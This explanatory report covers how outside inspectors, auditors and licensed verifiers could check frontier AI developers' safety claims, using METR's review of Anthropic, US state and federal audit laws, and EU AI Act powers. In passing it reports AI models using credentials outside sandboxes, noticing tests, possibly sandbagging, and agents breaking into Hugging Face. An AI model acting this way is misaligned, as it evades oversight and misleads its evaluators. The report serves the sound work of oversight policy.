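# Inspecting AI developers: graded findings, unlimited penalties and safety claims that cannot be checked directly

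## What safety claims AI developers make and what an inspection would check

Inspecting an AI developer means having people from outside the company examine how it builds, tests, guards and uses its models. Inspection mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A frontier developer usually publishes a safety framework, which lists the risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It releases each new model with a system card, a long document that contains test results and the company's own judgement of the risk. Both documents make many safety claims, which are statements that a model, a safeguard or the company's conduct keeps a stated risk acceptably low.

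The public has learned about these risks mainly from the companies, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. Lawmakers have begun to change that. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) sets out. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain powers to verify the companies' claims. The first compulsory outside audits in the United States begin in 2028, under an Illinois law. In a stricter regime, independent inspectors would grade their findings, and bad grades would carry penalties, possibly with no statutory maximum.

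### One claim, and what it took to check it

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company's own measurements showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models. Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors, and it has set a threshold at the point where this help lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development by the time it reaches this threshold.

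To check that claim, an outsider would need test scores for every model Anthropic has trained, including unreleased ones, over a period long enough to compare the old rate of progress with the new. Figures for computing power and staff would help to rule out other causes. The outsider would also need a way to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI, and a definition of "sustained".

Anthropic invited in METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI risk, and a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores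 on a composite of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

If the causes simply add up, those two numbers imply that AI alone accounts for a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. At the top of the confidence interval, the same sum gives about 2.4, which is above it. Lorica reports that the overall estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. These figures describe October, a few weeks after the system card, but METR faced the same uncertainty about an earlier date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the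 company's mid-July models was low, but still thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The wording of the threshold mattered as much as the data. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it again wrote that internal use did not double its pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that nobody could rule out a crossing, since the point estimate was 1.88 and 32 of 100 refits came out at 2 or more. He also quotes a filing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, updated the day after the release, in which the company declared the threshold met. It did so because its framework applies where it will "observe or expect" such acceleration, and it now expected it from future models. The two statements can both be true on that reading, and an inspector who had checked only the measurements would have missed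 why Anthropic declared the threshold met.

Self-assessment can be unreliable even when a developer acts in good faith. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. Three weeks before the Opus 5.5 release, it had also raised its own estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons not to rely on self-assessment. Developers cannot fully anticipate what their systems will do in the world, and the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company racing to ship it, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Sloppy arguments can also survive inside a company because nobody there challenges them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February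 report on the same research-automation risk, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weak point was a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that METR distrusted.

### Five kinds of claim

Safety claims differ in what would make them true, and so in what an inspector would have to look at.

The simplest claims are about conduct, where a company reports that it did something. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios before releasing Mythos 5.2, using a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that a model should not leave. An inspector can check this claim against run logs, dates and transcripts. Omissions are harder to check. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely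 shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result, so an accurate claim about conduct can still mislead. The Illinois audits will mostly cover claims of this kind, since the auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, not whether its models are safe.

Claims about safeguards concern the barriers around a model. A common one is that the company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model. Other safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable's extra safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. It also claims that these safeguards are as robust as the previous version's, although in early testing they blocked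 about 55% fewer requests. An inspector can test a safeguard by attacking it. A successful attack refutes the claim that the safeguard holds, but a failed attack is weaker evidence, and how much it shows depends on how hard and how long people tried. The same is true of Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards).

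Capability claims say that a model cannot do more than a certain level of harm-related work. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help synthesize known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). It reached the same judgement on Mythos 5.1, though "with some uncertainty". A single success would disprove such a claim, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, and notes that no expert team using the model in one exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but he asks which score would have triggered the threshold. Unless that score is written down, an inspector can repeat the exercise but has no standard for grading the result.

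A disposition claim is about what a model tends to do when it has the choice, in particular whether it pursues aims its developer does not know of. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means aims or conduct at odds with what the developer intends. Anthropic bases this on four supporting claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, training processes designed adversarially, the way it trained the current models and its alignment tests. METR reviewed this part of the report too, but on different terms from the 11-week study. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Because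 such a review checks only the argument, it can catch a bad inference but not a false premise about the model.

Claims about internal deployment concern the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company releases it. They overlap with the other four kinds of claim (the 2× claim, for example, is also partly a capability claim), but they deserve separate treatment because a released product gives little evidence about them. Anthropic argues in the same report that its monitoring and sandboxing would probably stop catastrophic harm from internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. Models used internally may be well ahead of anything on sale. The Indian Express reports that METR found three unreleased Anthropic models behind the recent acceleration, whose training runs ended between July and October.

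### Two senses of "cannot observe"

An inspector cannot observe some things because the company does not show them. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Readers of its findings see even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply ETV Bharat reprints, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. Whether or not the redactions were justified, Anthropic chose these limits, and a law or contract could require it to show more.

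Other things stay hidden even from an inspector who has the model, the staff and every file. In sandbox tests, for example, Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. Of all the recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also remarked most often that they might be in a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Training may have improved the model's behaviour generally or only in what looks like a test, and more access to the same test results would not show which. The problem is known as evaluation awareness, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the model's predecessor.

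A legal right of entry, with a fine for obstruction, addresses concealment by the company but does not directly reveal a hidden property of the model. The inspector has to infer that property from indirect evidence. Most disposition claims and the harder capability claims concern hidden properties of this kind. For most conduct and safeguard claims, the obstacle is concealment by the company.

### Inspection, audit, evaluation and approval

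Many disagreements about AI oversight come from loose use of terms such as "evaluation" and "verification". An evaluation is a test of a model's behaviour or abilities, and anyone can run one, including the developer. Brundage and colleagues distinguish it from verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true. For example, measuring how well Opus 5.5 finds software flaws is evaluation, while confirming that Anthropic measured the version it then released is verification.

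In the same paper, an audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The auditor produces an opinion, which should come with an assurance level, a statement of how much confidence the work supports. Inspection, the broadest term, covers any examination of a developer by an outsider with a mandate. The outsider may be a government official, an auditor under a law that uses that word, or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or certifies to do this work. An inspector may run evaluations, but may also read emails, interview engineers or test the locks.

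Pre-release approval adds a veto, which none of these has. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a regulator requiring a firm to run tests before some further step, such as releasing a product, and then using the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. These two elements strengthen each other. Because release depends on the results, firms test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods more closely. A company with other products in development also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that will rule on them.

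Regulators can inspect products without reviewing them before sale or requiring proof that they work, as American drug regulators did at first. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the federal government inspect medicines already on the market and remove them. Review before sale began only in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works was added in 1962.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the approval process used for medicines would work well for frontier AI yet. In medicine, the regulator knows that the product is a molecule, knows which firm is testing it, and can see that trials are taking place. It also knows where to look for trouble, because decades of research on liver damage from drugs have produced standard measurements and probabilities. Regulators have much less of this for AI. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or connects it to new software may change its risks, so it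 is unclear when it becomes a new product that needs a decision. There are no large samples of the gravest harms, and people may not have imagined some of them. AI firms are also harder to observe. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar existed for AI. Carpenter and Ezell do not call approval impossible, and they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules.

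This criticism applies only partly to inspection. The problem of defining the product largely disappears, because an inspector can examine the whole company and return when something changes, but the measurement problem remains in full. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways in which a regulator can end up ignorant: it never learns of the laboratory or the model, it sees the laboratory but not all the tests, it judges the original model but not a later modification, or it sees every test but the tests miss the dangerous behaviour. Better access would fix all of these except the last. An inspection regime also gives up the veto, which pressures drug companies to test thoroughly before anyone asks. Penalties are meant to supply that pressure instead.

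### From claim to penalty

An inspection regime has five stages. The developer makes a safety claim, and the inspector gets access to whatever bears on it, gathers evidence, and grades that evidence on a scale with several levels. The grade then determines the penalty, if any. A weakness at one stage limits every later stage. An inspector cannot test a vague claim, and if the evidence is poor, even a large fine is based on guesswork.

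In 2026, Anthropic's 2× claim went through the first three links of the chain and part of the fourth. The claim was fairly precise, and METR said it got more access than it had expected. The evidence was rich but ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. METR's verdict that a crossing was "plausible" is a kind of grade, though it belongs to no agreed scale, and a pass-or-fail inspection could not have recorded it. The process ended there. METR had come by invitation, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and no penalty depended on the verdict.

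## Who inspects, who pays and how independence is protected

Under a compulsory regime, inspectors would not need an invitation like the one METR had from Anthropic, but lawmakers still have to decide who chooses the inspector, who pays, who vouches for the inspector's competence and who can remove it. The American laws and bills of 2026 mostly leave choice and payment to the developer, but differ on who vouches for the inspector and who can remove it.

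### Auditors the developer hires

Illinois has the simplest arrangement, in which large AI developers must hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate these developers. It is also the first to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley confirms that neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's requires one. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

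Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer it covers to hire a third-party auditor every year and lets the developer pay for the work. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A lead auditor must sign the report, which must name everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The section creates no licence for auditors and does not limit how often a developer may replace one.

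The report also reaches the state through the developer, which has 30 days after receiving it to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even officials who request access receive the report with the permitted redactions, which makes it harder for the state to tell a thorough audit from a shallow one. The ban on result-linked fees removes the crudest financial pressure, but an auditor on a flat fee still has a reason to please the developer in order to win next year's contract.

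### Verifiers the government licenses

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-author. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office sets out the bill's tiers. A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor each year on terms close to those in Illinois. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO).

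The auditor only checks compliance, while the IVO judges whether the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan of its methods and staff and show that it is independent of the AI industry under conflict-of-interest rules. The Under Secretary would write those rules within 180 days of enactment. The developer would then choose one of the licensed IVOs.

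Several provisions of the FRONTIER Act discourage IVOs from being lenient. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and can demand the unredacted report with its supporting material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are.

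Under the toughest provision, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified are found to lack acceptable safeguards against catastrophe. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it spotted the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to carry it out. This gives an IVO a self-interested reason to record the weaknesses it finds. But revocation depends on someone discovering the failure, and a weak safeguard that nobody has exploited may go unnoticed for years. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small organizations might refuse the work without that protection, but it means that the worst penalty an IVO faces for carelessness is losing its licence.

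The bill had not passed by December 2026, and it lapses when the new Congress convenes in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July text would have overridden state audit laws such as the one in Illinois. Trahan's new version would override only weaker ones and add audits of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

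California has enacted a voluntary version, under which no developer has to hire an IVO. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or terminating them. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, misstatements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses if the amount does not depend on the findings. It must also be free of that company's control. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a completed audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

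According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to publish its own standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, the agency instead convenes working groups. These must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the companies' engineers will help shape the rules for their own inspectors.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors, due by January 1, 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed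 them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are taking part in its audit. It also has a general ban on relationships that would impair their independence. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

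### Registered evaluators and an industry-funded body

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each covered developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue the order. According to Baker Botts, the draft was still private in November and named no sponsor. Its account leaves open who would choose and pay the evaluators. Registration could involve little more than being listed, or it could have entry requirements as strict as those for a licence.

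Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested another option in July 2026: a standards body funded by the industry. American finance has long had one in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokerage firms fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. If companies pay into a common fund, no inspector depends on a single client. The companies can still collectively underfund the body or fill its board, so its independence would depend on who sets the fee and who appoints the directors.

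### What changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best test of these arrangements comes from pollution control in India, where the state of Gujarat had for years required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the others under the old one.

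Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant its auditor at random. A central fund, rather than the plant, paid auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff repeated the readings at a random sample of about a fifth of the places where auditors had taken them. In the second year, auditors' pay also rose with the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine soot and dust), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just under the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the standard when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from different incentives rather than better auditors. Emissions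 from plants under the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between plants), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how well random assignment, central payment or re-checks would work alone. AI lawmakers have so far adopted very little of the package.

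| Design | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who can bar an inspector | Gujarat reforms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No licensing body | None |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly auditor | Developer | Developer | No licensing body | None |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, among licensees | Developer | Under Secretary of Commerce | Re-checks, if ordered |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Client | Client | Government Operations Agency | None |
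| Anthropic's draft bill | Not public | Not public | Not public, though Commerce keeps the register | Not public |
| Industry-funded body | Depends on its charter | Industry | Depends on its charter | Central payment, if fees are pooled |
| Public inspectors | Government | Taxpayers, industry fees or both | Government | Payment and choice leave the developer |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official decides whether to order a re-check, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that any of their readings might be sampled for one. The bill could easily require random selection, since the Under Secretary can already order a repeat. None of the AI designs assigns inspectors at random, and none pays them for accuracy, although the threat of losing a licence over a bad verdict has partly the same effect as such pay.

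A more basic difference limits how far the Gujarat experiment applies to AI. In Gujarat, an engineer could climb the same chimney and repeat the reading to check whether the auditor had lied. There is no comparable measurement for a claim about a model's hidden aims, and two honest teams using the same inadequate test would reach the same wrong conclusion. Central payment and random assignment remove a motive for auditors to distort the result, but they don't improve the test.

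### The case for public inspectors

Government inspectors do not have to please a client. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union, to examine when governments do the work themselves. The regimes cover aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, securities, radio devices, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

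They scored each industry on factors such as the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. On a scale from 1 to 3, nuclear cybersecurity scored highest at 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43 and medical software at 2.29. Accounting and radio devices scored lowest, both at 1.43. Public bodies did more auditing where the scores were high and where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, officials help to write the tests, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and officials mainly watch the auditors.

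Advanced AI's score ranged from 1.7, below defence contractors' cybersecurity, to 2.86, above nuclear plants. The comparison therefore supports public inspection only for someone who already believes that AI's risks are severe and hard to check, which is much of what people disagree about.

Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or specialists they appoint, to handle the most dangerous model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings or to information that could help someone build a weapon. Private firms, overseen by a public body, could audit governance and most security, and run standardized tests that need only a model's answers. The appointed specialists deserve more attention than American bills have given them. They are private experts whose next job depends on the government's opinion of their work, an arrangement close to the one Duflo and colleagues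 built in Gujarat. Stein and colleagues warn that many appointed auditors in other industries still have conflicts of interest because they sell consulting to the companies they audit.

Public inspection needs more staff than most AI agencies have. In the US, auditing employed about 1,800 people for aviation and about 1,200 for medical devices. Stein and colleagues scaled these numbers to the AI industry's 2024 size of $25 billion a year and got 600 to 900 people from the aviation figures and 100 to 200 from the medical device figures. They conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditors, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They describe these figures as rough, and the number of auditors needed rises as the industry grows.

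The study describes how governments organize auditing but does not test whether the arrangement works. Some of its measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. Its more persuasive point is that in aviation, health care and nuclear cybersecurity, officials with continuing access first learned how to inspect, then wrote more standardized guidance, and over time could hand some of the work to private auditors. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act start with private auditors, before that guidance exists.

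Europe leans more towards the public model. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, and Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

A public body can come under pressure too. Both federal proposals put the Department of Commerce in charge of the register or the licences. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the department spent months investigating a customer of the chipmaker Nvidia for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whether or not the lawyers influenced that case, an official who licenses inspectors for the country's most valuable companies can expect to hear from those companies' lawyers.

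### Should insurers do the hiring?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that private experts will know more about AI than officials do, but objects to letting developers choose them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for the best rating, and the agencies competed by being lenient. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) expects competition among IVOs to make them more lenient too, even though it is meant to improve them, because developers choose which one to hire.

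Weil answers two replies from defenders of IVOs. The first is that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that grades too easily. Weil says this would require officials who can second-guess technical judgments and withstand powerful firms, and a government with such officials would have much less reason to outsource the work. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection, because its re-checks and outcome-based revocation give officials evidence beyond their own reading of a report. But somebody in the department still has to decide whether a model's safeguards were "acceptable".

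The other reply is that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests electrical goods for the manufacturers who pay it and has kept its reputation for a century. Weil says the comparison supports his side. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. The system of manufacturers paying survives today because the people a toaster might burn are usually the ones who bought it, and they want it tested properly. But much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who are not customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere.

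Weil's remedy is to make developers carry liability insurance, so that the insurer inspects them or hires someone who will. The insurer has to pay the claims if it is too lenient with a dangerous developer, but it loses the client if it charges too much. It also has a reason to keep watching for as long as the policy runs, and can make cover conditional on the developer fixing problems. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires it to judge AI models. Weil bases this arrangement on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate vehicles.

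Insurers have little accident data on frontier AI, but Weil argues that they covered the first satellites and nuclear reactors without any, and that they can charge more where a developer is hard to assess. Secrecy would then raise a developer's premiums, which is attractive for an inspection regime. He also argues that policies can keep up with fast changes in AI, because commercial cover runs for a year at a time and a major event, such as a new frontier training run, could trigger a fresh assessment.

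Weil largely concedes that insurance works less well for the largest disasters. He puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, which no private insurer could cover. If a loss would bankrupt an insurer in any case, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold them accountable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of extreme risks and consider making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. He argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, also reduce the extreme risks.

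That last argument is plausible for model theft but less so for hidden aims, because a model with hidden aims might cause no claims until it caused a very large one. An insurer that underprices a one-in-fifty-year event will also probably look well run for decades, while winning clients from more careful rivals. The definitions of catastrophe in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Insurance looks most useful for losses near that threshold, and Weil's own account gives little reason to rely on it for much larger ones.

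In July, when he thought SB 813 had failed, Weil criticized a version that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. The law Newsom signed in September does not include that protection, but Weil's complaint about who picks and pays the inspectors still applies.

### Skill and independence

All these designs draw on the same small group of people. Those who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities have usually worked with such models for a long time, and the developers have most of the models, computing power and well-paid jobs. Strict independence rules shrink the group further. A ban on inspectors who recently worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who know where its tests are weak, and a ban on working for a developer afterwards would discourage people from becoming inspectors. California gave no public explanation for dropping its 12-month bans,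 but a shortage of qualified auditors would be a good reason.

An inspector can also depend on a developer for computing power. Stan reports that when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it used free computing credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000. The credits gave OpenAI no formal say over the findings, but an inspector that cannot afford its own tests needs the goodwill of the company it is testing. A law that covers only fees and shareholdings would not cover such a gift.

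Small numbers also weaken the threat of removal. With only three IVOs, revoking one licence would remove a third of the country's inspection capacity, so an official would hesitate to do it. Stein and colleagues assumed six leading developers when they estimated AI market concentration. If three IVOs shared six clients equally, losing one client would cost an IVO half its income, and it would know this when writing its report. On the other hand, a developer would have only two other IVOs to choose from, which a confident IVO could use as leverage. Random assignment would work even with three IVOs, although each would then learn the secrets of competing companies.

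Illinois's delay to 2028 leaves roughly a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The FRONTIER Act lets an IVO subcontract specialized work under the same conflict rules. A scarce expert could therefore serve several IVOs without joining any. Stein and colleagues suggest that outsiders practise on openly available models, and that governments keep a pool of accredited experts for when work surges. For the hardest tests, they suggest teams that include senior people from the developer alongside officials and appointed experts. Such a team would know far more about the model than outsiders alone, but some of its members would work for the company whose claims it was checking.

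## What inspectors may enter, read and test

A skilled and independent inspector will still learn little if the developer decides what they see. The European Union offers the most fully worked-out example of a legal right to see more, because its rules cover every step from the first letter to the developer's reply, and officials began using them in August 2026. Articles 91 to 94 of the EU's AI Act give inspection powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through its AI Office. These powers apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, a wider group than frontier developers, and the Act places extra duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing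 Act*.

### The letter, the documents and the interviews

An EU inspection starts with a letter. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the technical and safety documents that the Act requires a developer to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The letter must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

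The developer therefore has notice. Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter a building. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets Commission officials enter the premises of the largest online platforms and examine their records. A surprise visit to an AI developer would help most with claims about conduct and physical security, since staff would have no time to prepare. It would help less with claims about what a model can do, because the model has the same abilities with or without notice, as long as the developer presents the same one.

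Documents are most useful for checking conduct claims, because the Commission can ask for the run logs. They can also show who inside the company may use an unreleased model and what monitoring covers that use. For capability and disposition claims, they show only what the developer's own tests found.

Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as an engineer's doubts about a test or a result that a manager softened. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* lists interviews with employees among the EU's powers, but Articles 91 to 93 do not mention them. The Commission can send written questions, but the company's lawyers may write the answers. It has also opened a confidential whistleblower tool, which helps only if someone on the staff knows something is wrong and is willing to risk reporting it. Even employees who speak frankly in an interview may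 be mistaken about a model.

### From the customer's view to the employee's

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may access and evaluate a model on two grounds. It may check compliance if the answers to a document request under Article 91 were insufficient, or it may investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The office must therefore request documents before it tests a model for compliance, but it can investigate a systemic risk without requesting them first.

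The Act mentions only source code, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which software sends requests to a model and receives answers) and "further appropriate technical means". The implementing regulation specifies what those means include.

An API gives the inspector roughly the access a customer has. It suits claims about safeguards, because the inspector can attack the same filters that customers meet. A harmless answer is weak evidence for claims about capability, because the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it can. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, cites METR's early tests of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its set-up could not reliably detect sandbagging.

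Filters cause a similar difficulty, because when a model refuses to help with a weapon, an inspector using the product cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is hiding it. Uuk therefore asked for access to two versions, one with safeguards and one without. The final regulation does not mention a version without safeguards, but it forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission could argue that a filter is such a constraint.

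An inspector who has the model weights can retrain the model to reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss, and can study its internal calculations as it runs. The regulation also covers access to "inspect and modify the system state", which would let an inspector change the information the model is using halfway through a task and see how it responds. These methods strengthen tests of capability and give some indirect evidence about disposition, but nobody can determine a model's aims just by reading its weights.

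Inspectors need access to source code and hosting infrastructure, not only the weights, to determine who could copy the weights, whether the monitoring runs, and whether customers receive the version that the developer tested.

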